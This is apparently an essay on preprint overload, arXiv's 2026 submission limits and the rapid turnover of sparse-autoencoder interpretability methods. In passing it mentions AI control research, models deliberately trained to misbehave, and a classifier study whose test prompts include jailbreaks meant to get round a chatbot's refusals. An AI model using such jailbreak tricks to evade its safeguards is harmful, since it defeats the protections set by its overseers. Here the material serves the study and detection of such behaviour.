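Paying reviewers may speed up reviews. At the 2025 conference, where the founders offered reviewers up to $500 each, the first reports arrived promptly, but replies to the authors after the event were slower. The conference deadline may explain some of that difference.

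MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open to all authors from 22 October 2026. That day, its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total, and the editors had found three.

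## The case for limiting the number of papers

People who publish directly on the web rely on colleagues and readers to check their work, and people who favour peer review rely on referees. Others argue that none of these checkers have enough time, because researchers now submit more papers than anyone can read or even moderate, so the number of papers is the first problem to fix. arXiv has gone furthest in acting on this view, and since October 2026 it has limited how many papers one person can submit.

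### How many papers there are

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, announced the limit and gave the figures behind it. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double the first time but only two the second, so annual growth rose from about 10% to about 40%. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

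The growth varies by field. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to Avasthi (2026), an open-science advocate who opposes the limit. In economics, the blogger paulgp found no sharp rise in papers on arXiv and only modest growth at the National Bureau of Economic Research, which lets few economists post to its working-paper series.

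Conferences are growing too. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 12,249 papers in 2025. They accept 20 to 30% of submissions, so they received about 41,000 to 61,000. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 11,979 papers, which implies 40,000 to 60,000 submissions. These totals count many papers more than once, because researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference.

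The number of AI safety papers accepted at the conferences has grown faster than the total. The counts below come from a language model given the title and abstract of every accepted paper.

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
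| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The boundary between AI safety and neighbouring topics, such as fairness, is fuzzy, so counts of AI safety papers vary widely with the definition used. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a group that tracks research on emerging technology, estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles came out between 2018 and 2023. The three-conference count for 2019 to 2023 is 215. ETO's estimate is much higher because it covers far more venues and deliberately uses a very broad definition that includes security. ETO also found that AI safety research grew by 312% over the period but was still only about 2% of AI research. Anyone who quotes a number of AI safety papers in a grant application should say what it includes.

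The number of papers also varies widely by topic. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, 657 are about interpretability. Only nine are about control, which is research on keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. Five are about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. A newcomer to either of these last two topics will find almost nothing in these proceedings and has to look at preprints, reports and blog posts.

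### What one reader can cover

Nobody can follow all of arXiv. It received an average of 1,345 submissions a day in September, and reading one day's abstracts at one minute each would take more than 22 hours.

A psychologist who wants to follow only AI safety has a better chance. If ICLR and ICML accept safety papers at the same rate as other papers, the 999 accepted in 2026 would come from roughly 3,300 to 5,000 submissions. If authors also post every submission as a preprint, the psychologist would have 13 to 20 abstracts to read on each of 250 working days, which would take 27 to 40 minutes a day at two minutes each. If one paper in 20 deserves two hours of careful reading, that adds 330 to 500 hours a year, or at least eight full working weeks.

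This estimate is rough, because it counts resubmitted papers twice and leaves out NeurIPS, company websites and forums. But it's good enough to show that following the whole field takes almost as much time as a second job.

Following one subfield is much easier. If interpretability makes up 28% of submissions, as it does of accepted papers, a specialist can manage the four to six abstracts a day and about 95 to 140 hours of careful reading a year. The hard part for a newcomer is knowing which paper in 20 to read carefully, and limiting the number of papers would help with that only if it removed mostly bad ones.

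The case for a limit is much stronger for arXiv's moderators than for a reader with a narrow interest, because moderators can't skip anything. Even at two minutes each, the September submissions would take about 1,345 hours of volunteer time, not counting closer checks of doubtful papers. The number of submissions held back for those checks has risen even faster than the rejection rate. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv told CERN Courier that this increase was a major strain on staff and volunteers.

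### arXiv's rules from October 2025 to October 2026

arXiv tightened its rules in several steps. The first was the peer-review requirement for computer-science surveys and position papers, which arXiv announced on 31 October 2025 in *Attention Authors*. (A position paper argues for an opinion and doesn't report new results.) arXiv explained that it was receiving many low-effort articles that were "little more than annotated bibliographies", as the technology news site 404 Media reported. The rule spares moderators these articles, but it also delays good surveys.

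SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further and stopped taking papers about AI models altogether in November 2025. For about three months, the only AI papers it accepted were some empirical studies of AI in society, case by case. Cohen (2026), who directs the server, explained that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, give them time to write a policy, and encourage authors who write about AI to find other outlets.

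arXiv's next step concerned new authors. Until January 2026, someone submitting for the first time needed only an email address from a university or similar institution. Since 21 January, an established arXiv author in the same field has had to endorse them, according to Library Learning Space (2026). People who have already posted in that section of arXiv are exempt. An eminent psychologist who has never posted in computer science would therefore need an endorsement for a first paper on language models. Co-authorship can help: in mathematics, for instance, *Math Endorsement* offers possible automatic endorsement to people who have an institutional address and have registered themselves as authors of a paper that a colleague submitted.

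In May, arXiv added a one-year ban for authors if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted AI output without checking it, such as references to papers that don't exist. Some banned authors will then need to get their work through peer review before arXiv accepts it, typically for three papers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research-integrity experts liked the idea but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale.

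The general limit came on 1 October 2026. Each person can now make two submissions per calendar month, across all subjects, and can have at most three active at any time. Only the first part was new, as the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out, because the limit of three dates from 2024. The details matter for anyone planning to submit:

- A paper counts only towards the limit of the person who submits it, so co-authors keep their own two.
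- A rejected paper counts, because moderators have already spent time on it.
- A paper that the author deletes before arXiv announces it does not count.
- New versions of an existing paper have a separate limit of one a week, which starts only after the fifth version. Authors can still correct their mistakes.

arXiv's argument for the limit is that writing used to take long enough to restrain authors by itself. Moderators had to slow down only the few people who submitted far more than anyone else, and AI tools have removed that restraint. Boboris called the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

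Another argument for limits is fairness. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many bad papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Good papers could then wait days or weeks, a serious delay for a server that normally takes hours to a few days.

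### Objections to the limit

Avasthi, who drafted a reply to arXiv with the help of Anthropic's Claude, thinks arXiv is wrong to let the number of hours volunteers can spare determine how much science enters the record each month, when that should depend on how much science people do. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may get from one question to the next in days, and so reaches the limit first, even if every paper is sound.

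Avasthi also argues that the limit punishes the wrong people. If a small group causes most of the trouble, arXiv could restrict that group. A lab that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters, has to wait or find another submitter, while a paper mill, a business that produces fake research for sale, can rotate its submitters. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to rotate submitters too, for innocent reasons.

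The wait itself does fairly little harm. A student with five chapters can post the last one in the third month, while a journal might take a year or two over any of them. Counting rejected papers toward the limit seems more harmful. An author with an unusual paper now risks losing half of the month's allowance to a moderator's quick judgement, and may decide not to submit it. Avasthi is particularly worried about small contributions, such as a negative result or a single figure with its data, which journals rarely want and which preprint servers were supposed to make easy to share. AI safety has many of these, and some already appear as informal updates on company websites.

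Avasthi would rather use AI to handle the extra papers. Authors could attach the data, code and version history that real research leaves behind, and software could check whether the statistics follow from the data. Papers that passed would be posted quickly, and the rest would wait for a person to review them. This sounds better than a limit if it works, but arXiv would have to build it first. It would also work poorly for some AI safety research, because companies often experiment on models they don't release.

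### A model of too many papers and too little attention

An economist at Corvinus University of Budapest has worked out some of this argument mathematically. In the model of Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, AI makes papers cheaper to write, but readers have the same number of hours to check them. Each author has a reputation $\rho$, the probability that one of their papers is correct. A reader gains $V$ from using a correct result and loses $D$ from using a wrong one. Checking a paper costs $c$. The reader has three choices, with these expected payoffs:

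$$\text{ignore: } 0 \qquad \text{trust: } \rho V-(1-\rho)D \qquad \text{check: } \rho V-c$$

Readers do better to check a paper than ignore it when the author's reputation $\rho$ is above $c/V$, and better to check it than trust it when $\rho$ is below $1-c/D$. With $V=1$, $D=2$ and $c=0.2$, they check authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9. When more papers compete for the same hours, the burden of checking, $c$, effectively rises. At $c=0.5$, readers check only authors with reputations between 0.5 and 0.75. At $c=2/3$, they stop checking altogether, ignoring everyone with a reputation below two thirds and believing everyone above it.

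So readers skip papers by unknown authors and are less critical of papers by famous ones. Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees saw the same paper under different names. Of the referees who saw only a Nobel laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only a junior co-author's name. In AI safety, readers would presumably be similarly lenient toward papers from a well-known lab.

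This part of the model supports people who want fewer papers. The second part is more awkward for them, because it concerns filters. Suppose readers give up on the papers and ask an AI to report what most of them conclude. A share $s$ of the papers just repeat the answer of one AI model, so they are all right or all wrong together. The others are independent, and each is correct with probability $q$. If the AI is wrong, the summary is still right as long as the correct independent papers form a majority:

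$$(1-s)\,q>\tfrac12, \quad\text{or}\quad s<1-\frac{1}{2q}$$

With $q=0.8$, the summary survives until AI-written papers reach 37.5% of the literature. Now suppose an AI referee screens the papers first. It accepts everything that agrees with it, but accepts a dissenting paper only with probability $r$. The threshold falls to

$$1-\frac{1}{q(1+r)}$$

Suppose that 30 out of 100 papers repeat an AI's wrong answer, and that of the 70 independent papers, 56 are right and 14 are wrong. Without a filter, correct papers outnumber wrong ones by 56 to 44. If the referee accepts only half of the papers that disagree with the AI, 28 correct papers remain against 44 wrong ones. If the referee accepts fewer than a quarter of them, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when nobody has used AI to write a paper.

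Kuhle proposes that the summary draw on unrefereed preprints, and that peer review be used only to certify individual papers for human readers. The paper therefore criticises arXiv's October 2025 rule for using peer review as a filter, which it argues a preprint server should avoid.

That criticism is weaker than the mathematics behind it. The rule covers surveys and position papers, but original studies, which contain the independent evidence, can still be posted without review. The damage also depends on referees favouring agreement regardless of whether a paper is right. Kuhle cites evidence that language models often share errors, but assumes how referees treat dissent. A good human referee might reject more wrong papers than right ones, which would improve the summary.

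The model doesn't include a limit on submissions per person, and adding one could well make the summaries more accurate. If 80 careful authors write one paper a month and 20 others copy an AI's answer into ten papers each, the copied papers are 200 out of 280, or 71%. If the AI's answer is wrong, most papers are then wrong. With a limit of two papers per person, the copied papers are 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the independent papers are the majority again. Unlike a referee's decision, the limit doesn't depend on what a paper concludes. It only works if the copiers don't recruit extra submitters, the weakness that arXiv's critics identified.

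Kuhle's model also partly supports Avasthi. If AI reduces the effort of checking papers faster than the effort of writing them, readers go back to checking papers by famous authors and reading papers by unknown ones, and a limit would be unnecessary.

### What has happened since

Submissions did not fall in the first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put the October total at 42,152, a new record and 4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, less than the average of nearly 3% a month that 40% annual growth implies. The slower growth might be a slight effect of the limit, but one month of data is too little to distinguish that from ordinary variation. The article came out on 11 November, too early to include November's total.

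A large drop in submissions was never very likely, because the limit doesn't affect anyone who submits one or two papers a month, and people above it can ask a co-author to submit. Total submissions are also a poor measure of success, since arXiv mainly wants to stop a few authors from taking up the moderators' time. The number of support tickets and the wait for an ordinary paper would be better measures.

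Some papers will move to other repositories. After arXiv's October 2025 rule, Stanford Libraries told the university's computer scientists that they could put their surveys and position papers in its repository and get a DOI immediately. A newcomer who searches only arXiv would miss these papers.

None of arXiv's rules apply to a company's own website. Anthropic or OpenAI can post as many articles there as it likes, including surveys and position papers, without an endorsement. Even on arXiv, the limit barely restricts a large lab. Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders has 20 authors, who could submit 40 papers a month between them if each was eligible to submit, while an independent researcher working alone can submit two.

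## How quickly one interpretability method changed: sparse autoencoder training, 2023 to 2025

How long a newcomer can wait for peer review depends on how quickly methods change. People who publish on the web think a reviewed paper often describes a method its authors have already dropped. Those who favour peer review can reply that only the details change this quickly, and that newcomers don't need them. Sparse autoencoders are a useful test case because Anthropic has repeatedly described how it trains them. Between October 2023 and April 2024, it recommended one fix for a common training problem, replaced it with another, and then dropped that one too.

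### Superposition

A model's activations are the outputs of its neurons. Single activations are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

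Two neurons can represent three features, for example, if each feature has its own direction in the plane and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\;0)\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\;0.866)\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\;-0.866)$$

When feature 2 is active with strength 2 and the others are off, the two activations are $(-1,\;1.732)$. The dot products of this pair with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only feature 2, at the right strength. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel out and both activations are zero. Superposition works only if the features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

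### The sparse autoencoder and its loss function

In a real model, nobody knows the features' directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from many recorded activations. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts to rebuild the activations:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

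Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token, $f$ is the list of feature strengths and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constants that the SAE also learns. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation lists from a layer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features, and mostly analysed one with 4,096.

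With eight times as many features as neurons, there are countless ways to rebuild the same activations, and most of them are meaningless. Training therefore looks for a reconstruction that is both accurate and sparse, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}}+\underbrace{\lambda\sum_i f_i}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. A penalty on the sum of the strengths is called an L1 penalty. Bricken and colleagues kept every direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the strengths and doubling the lengths of all the directions.

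The L1 penalty makes active features look weaker than they are, an error known as shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single feature whose true strength is 1. If the SAE estimates the strength as $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=1$, the SAE therefore estimates ½, even though $f=1$ would reconstruct the activation perfectly.

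The penalty can also kill features. If it pushes a feature's input to the ReLU below zero for every text, the feature's output is always zero. The ReLU's slope is also zero there, so training stops changing the feature's encoder weights and the feature stays dead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that up to 90% of features died without measures to prevent it.

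### Dead features: three recipes in six months

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by "neuron resampling". After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, they looked for features that had not been active in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss on that input, which favored inputs the SAE handled badly. The chosen input, scaled to length 1, became the feature's new direction. The feature's new encoder weights pointed the same way but were scaled to a fifth of the average length for live features, so the revived feature started weakly and disturbed the others less.

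Resampling gave more interpretable features than training without it, but it also made the loss jump suddenly. Bricken and colleagues thought better versions probably existed.

In January 2024, Anthropic recommended a different method, "ghost grads". The name refers to gradients, the slopes that training follows. Dead features have none, so the method supplies an artificial one at each step:

1. Run the SAE as usual and record the residual, the part of the activations that it failed to rebuild.
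2. Run it again with only the dead features, meaning those inactive for 2 million tokens, and with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. An exponential always has a positive slope, so these features now get a gradient.
3. Scale the dead features' output to half the length of the residual.
4. Measure the squared error between this output and the residual.
5. Scale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and add it to the loss.

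Training then moves the dead features towards whatever the live ones fail to capture. Anthropic reported very few dead features, often none, and results at least as good as those from resampling with the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the compute needed, but a smaller SAE with ghost grads was often still the better use of compute, because more than half the features in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

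In February, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its code had marked every feature as dead for the first part of training, so ghost grads had acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The team had also seen little benefit from ghost grads in its first experiments on larger models, and said it did not really understand when or why the method helped.

In March, Anthropic withdrew the recommendation. After it made other changes to its training, including bug fixes, several earlier improvements, such as ghost grads, no longer helped.

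The new recipe came out in April. Anthropic now used neither resampling nor ghost grads, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. It thought the most important change was to let the directions have any length and to include that length in the penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

Halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction now leaves the penalty unchanged, so training no longer has to hold the lengths fixed. The recipe also raised $\lambda$ from zero over the first 5% of training, which probably gives features time to become useful before the full penalty applies. Anthropic had not tested each change separately.

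Dead features became a problem again in larger SAEs. The April recipe had worked for SAEs with up to several million features. In May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* included an SAE with 34 million features. Gao and colleagues pointed out that only 12 million of these were alive, which means about 65% were dead.

### Ghost grads outside Anthropic

Meanwhile, other people had built ghost grads into their own software. One public training library added the method soon after the January update, but its author had left a ReLU inside the exponential. This made the slope zero again for dead features, so they got no help. The mistake was easy to miss because the author had also made the SAEs smaller, which reduces the number of dead features anyway. *A note on ghost grads* points out a different error in a couple of independent implementations, which added the decoder's constant $b_d$ to the dead features'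 output before comparing it with the residual.

Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from April 2024, reports tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Ghost grads kept features alive but typically did worse than resampling. With the same number of active features, replacing the language model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction made its predictions worse if the SAE was trained with ghost grads than if it was trained with resampling.

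The DeepMind team also found a likely reason, which is that ghost grads gave each dead feature a larger update when fewer features were dead. A lone dead feature in a large SAE got an update orders of magnitude larger than if many had been dead. When the team multiplied the extra loss by the fraction of features that were dead, ghost grads worked about as well as resampling. This probably also explains why Anthropic's bug helped, since treating every feature as dead shrinks the update to each one. After this correction, imitating the bug brought no further gain.

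Google DeepMind saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling. It also tried some of Anthropic's other February suggestions and adopted only one, setting beta1, a parameter of the training algorithm, to zero. Anthropic had already changed its mind about beta1 in March, and its April recipe set it to 0.9, so even specialists who read and tested the updates were slightly behind.

### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU

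While Anthropic adjusted its penalty, other labs worked on the activation function, the step that decides which features are active. With a ReLU, this step also sets each feature's strength. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two in their Gated SAE and applied the L1 penalty only to deciding which features are active, so it no longer shrank their strengths. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction, although each training step required up to 50% more compute.

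In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest feature strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the number of active features directly. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a term that, like ghost grads, trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4's activations, had 16 million features, of which only 7% were dead.

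In July, DeepMind followed its Gated SAE with another design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An input slightly above zero is often noise, and the threshold $\theta$ removes it while leaving strong features at full strength. The penalty is $\lambda$ times L0, the number of active features. Earlier SAEs were not trained on this count because it changes in jumps and so has no useful slope. But its average over many tokens changes smoothly with $\theta$, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the slope of that average from the tokens whose inputs fall close to the threshold.

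For a given number of active features, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations more accurately than Gated SAEs and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. The standard Gated SAE is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE too, so the main change since April was the training method. The July experiments also support Anthropic's April recipe, because Gated SAEs no longer needed resampling once their penalty included the directions' lengths.

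A reader who waited for peer review would have been behind current methods throughout this period. The Gated paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, five months after *Jumping Ahead*. By the time the TopK paper appeared at ICLR in April 2025, Anthropic had published another training method.

### The return of the tanh penalty

That recipe used an idea that Anthropic had set aside a year earlier. In February 2024, the team had tried to reduce shrinkage by replacing the L1 penalty, $Ax$ for a feature of strength $x$, with $(A/B)\tanh(Bx)$. Their slopes show the difference:

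$$\frac{d}{dx}\,Ax=A\qquad\qquad \frac{d}{dx}\,\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)=A\,\mathrm{sech}^2(Bx)$$

Both slopes equal $A$ when a feature is barely active. The L1 slope stays at $A$ as the feature gets stronger, while the tanh slope falls to 42% of $A$ at $Bx=1$, 7% at $Bx=2$ and 1% at $Bx=3$. So the tanh penalty still pushes weak features towards zero but hardly shrinks strong ones.

SAEs trained with the tanh penalty were better on both sparsity and reconstruction, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to features that were active far too often, some on more than 10% of tokens. They could not fix the problem "despite significant effort", and concluded that the penalty no longer looked promising.

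In August 2024, Anthropic tried tanh again in a comparison of several SAE designs, and the problem no longer appeared. The team's best guess was that the April training changes had fixed it, but nobody had tested this.

In January 2025, Anthropic combined the tanh penalty with JumpReLU:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda_S\sum_i\tanh\big(4f_i\lVert d_i\rVert\big)+\text{a small term for inactive features}$$

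With the factor of 4, the slope is down to 7% for a feature of strength 0.5 whose direction has length 1. The last term gently pushes inactive features towards their thresholds. The recipe therefore again included a remedy for dead features, nine months after Anthropic had reported that it didn't need one. Anthropic later corrected the page's formula for the SAE's starting values. The page also gives two defaults for $\lambda_S$, about 10 in one paragraph and 20 in another, so anyone reproducing the recipe has to try both.

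Outsiders mostly ignored Anthropic's informal update on JumpReLU training for months because it came without code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification, according to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post from later in 2025. According to the post, DeepMind's original JumpReLU SAEs trained so slowly that they looked broken for about the first billion tokens, and Anthropic's version did not have this problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses the recipe and cites the update as it would any paper. SAELens, a public library for training SAEs, also includes the recipe. A newcomer who judged the recipe by how many people used it in the spring of 2025 would have underrated it.

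| Date | Lab | What keeps features sparse | Remedy for dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic | L1 penalty | Resampling |
| January 2024 | Anthropic | L1 penalty | Ghost grads |
| April 2024 | Anthropic | L1 penalty that includes direction length | None |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gated, with L1 on the gate only | Resampling |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | TopK, no penalty | Extra loss term |
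| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | JumpReLU with L0 penalty | No extra loss term |
| January 2025 | Anthropic | JumpReLU with tanh penalty | Small term for inactive features |

### What stayed the same

All seven recipes train the SAE to rebuild the activations as accurately as possible from a few active features. A newcomer who understood the October 2023 loss function could have followed the January 2025 update without much trouble, but the 2023 settings were out of date within months. This evidence suggests that both sides are partly right, since a reviewed paper is a good way to learn what an SAE is but a poor source for current training methods.

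The objective was still in use well after 2025. Researchers dispute whether SAEs are useful enough to justify the effort, but in June 2026 Anthropic was still using them to study safety-relevant behaviour and was experimenting with a version that reconstructs the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) still revives dead features by resampling, which Bricken and colleagues introduced nearly three years earlier. Recent papers can also get the history wrong. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) credits both resampling and ghost grads to the same 2023 source, although ghost grads first appeared in the January 2024 update.

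Telling whether one SAE is better than another also remained difficult. Bricken and colleagues could not find a satisfactory single measure of quality, so they relied partly on looking at features by hand. When they had Claude score how well it could explain features, features from a network with random weights got a higher median score than features from the trained network. The random network's features often responded to just one token, which made them easy to explain.

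Numerical measures of the same SAE's quality can differ greatly. When the reconstruction from Gao and colleagues' largest SAE replaces GPT-4's real activations at one layer, the SAE preserves 98.2% of the model's performance, compared with replacing the activations with zeros. But the model then predicts text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues also warn against aiming only for better reconstruction with fewer active features, because an infinitely large SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time without explaining anything.

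Anthropic's August 2024 comparison of SAE designs shows how hard it is to judge features independently of training loss. In one of its tests, Claude was given examples that activated each of two features and had to match a new example to the correct feature. The newer designs beat the original SAE on the comparison's tests, but the tests could not reliably distinguish the newer designs from each other. The team had also chosen the tests because their scores improved as the training loss fell. The results are therefore weak evidence that a lower loss means better features, since a test whose scores did not improve would have been dropped.

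Toy models with known features would avoid this circularity, but they are of little use for comparing remedies for dead features, because Google DeepMind found that SAEs usually recover their features perfectly without resampling or ghost grads. To find out whether the 2025 recipe finds better features than the 2023 one, researchers would need to train SAEs with both recipes on the same real model, using the same amount of compute, and judge the features by a test that was not chosen for its agreement with the loss.

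## How quickly interpretability methods replace one another

When a training recipe changes, a newcomer only has to update some settings, but when researchers abandon a method, the months spent learning it may be wasted. Between June 2024 and May 2026, researchers released six interpretability methods meant to do something that SAEs could not, or about one every four months.

| Method | Main paper | Where it first appeared | What it was meant to add |
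|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | June 2024 | Preprint | Features that show a step of computation |
| Crosscoder | October 2024 | Preliminary note on Anthropic's site | One set of features for several layers or two models |
| Attribution graph | March 2025 | Anthropic's site | A map of how features lead to an answer |
| Weight-sparse transformer | November 2025 | OpenAI preprint | A model that is simpler to begin with |
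| Activation oracle | December 2025 | Preprint | Answers to questions about activations |
| Natural language autoencoder | May 2026 | Anthropic's site | Descriptions of activations in words |

This list shows how often new methods arrive, and people who publish on the web can cite it as a reason not to wait for referees. It doesn't show whether the old methods go out of use. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good test of that, because they had the highest reputation in 2024 and the worst results in 2025.

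### What SAEs found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's 2023 work used a one-layer model, so nobody knew whether SAEs would work on a model people actually use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

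The best-known feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues checked their labels for this and three other features by having Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 examples that activated them. The strongest activations fitted the labels well, while weak ones often came from related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks.

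This check shows that the bridge is usually there when the feature is strongly active, but not that the feature is active whenever a text mentions the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring the second property, which matters more for safety because a "deception" feature that is inactive during half of a model's lies would be an unreliable way to detect them.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reported features related to deception, security flaws in code and biological weapons, but warned against reading much into them. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, so finding one isn't evidence that the model lies.

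### The disappointing tests of 2025

In April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs. The team made that research a lower priority the following year, after testing whether SAEs helped with a task unrelated to interpretability.

The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for the final test. Some harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked only for a dangerous sentence to be put in capital letters. The test set deliberately used different tricks from the training set.

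Smith and colleagues compared a classifier limited to a few SAE features with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, much like logistic regression. They expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts and worse on unfamiliar ones, because it can pick up any accidental pattern in thousands of activations. The SAE classifier should have been more robust.

The linear probe generalized better instead, scoring 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. A single SAE feature could not even fit the training set. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

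A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions was also less accurate, mostly on the unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues decided to stop fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and speculated that the field had over-invested in it, though they did not call SAEs useless.

A single task is limited evidence, and the probe's score of 0.999 left almost no room for another method to do better. The SAEs had also helped improve the probe's training data. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed differences like this before the comparison. Otherwise, the probe would probably have learned them and done worse on new prompts.

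*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which was peer-reviewed at ICML, reports a broader comparison. Across many datasets, classifiers built on SAE features did worse on average than simple baselines such as logistic regression. The SAE classifiers sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of other classifiers did not consistently improve results. Simple baselines could also find the kind of dataset fault that the question-mark feature had exposed.

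The two studies are less independent than they look, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda are authors of both. But in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the ICML team wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win". They described a pattern in which SAEs looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers worked hard on a baseline.

The post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. If so, much of the progress from one SAE recipe to the next between 2023 and 2025 was on a metric that users had little reason to care about.

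Both studies mainly tested whether SAEs can find a concept that researchers have already labelled. Labels give a probe an obvious advantage. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model has no labels. Most later methods were designed for that situation or to explain how a model reaches its answer.

### Crosscoders

An SAE is trained on activations from one place in one model. If researchers train separate SAEs on a model before and after post-training, they have no reliable way to match the two lists of features. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of both models together. Each feature has one strength but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a feature's direction in the original model has length zero, post-training should have added that feature.

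The RSS Parrot feed dates Anthropic's note on crosscoders to 25 October 2024. LessWrong's *transformer circuits* listing has an open-source replication from 27 October.

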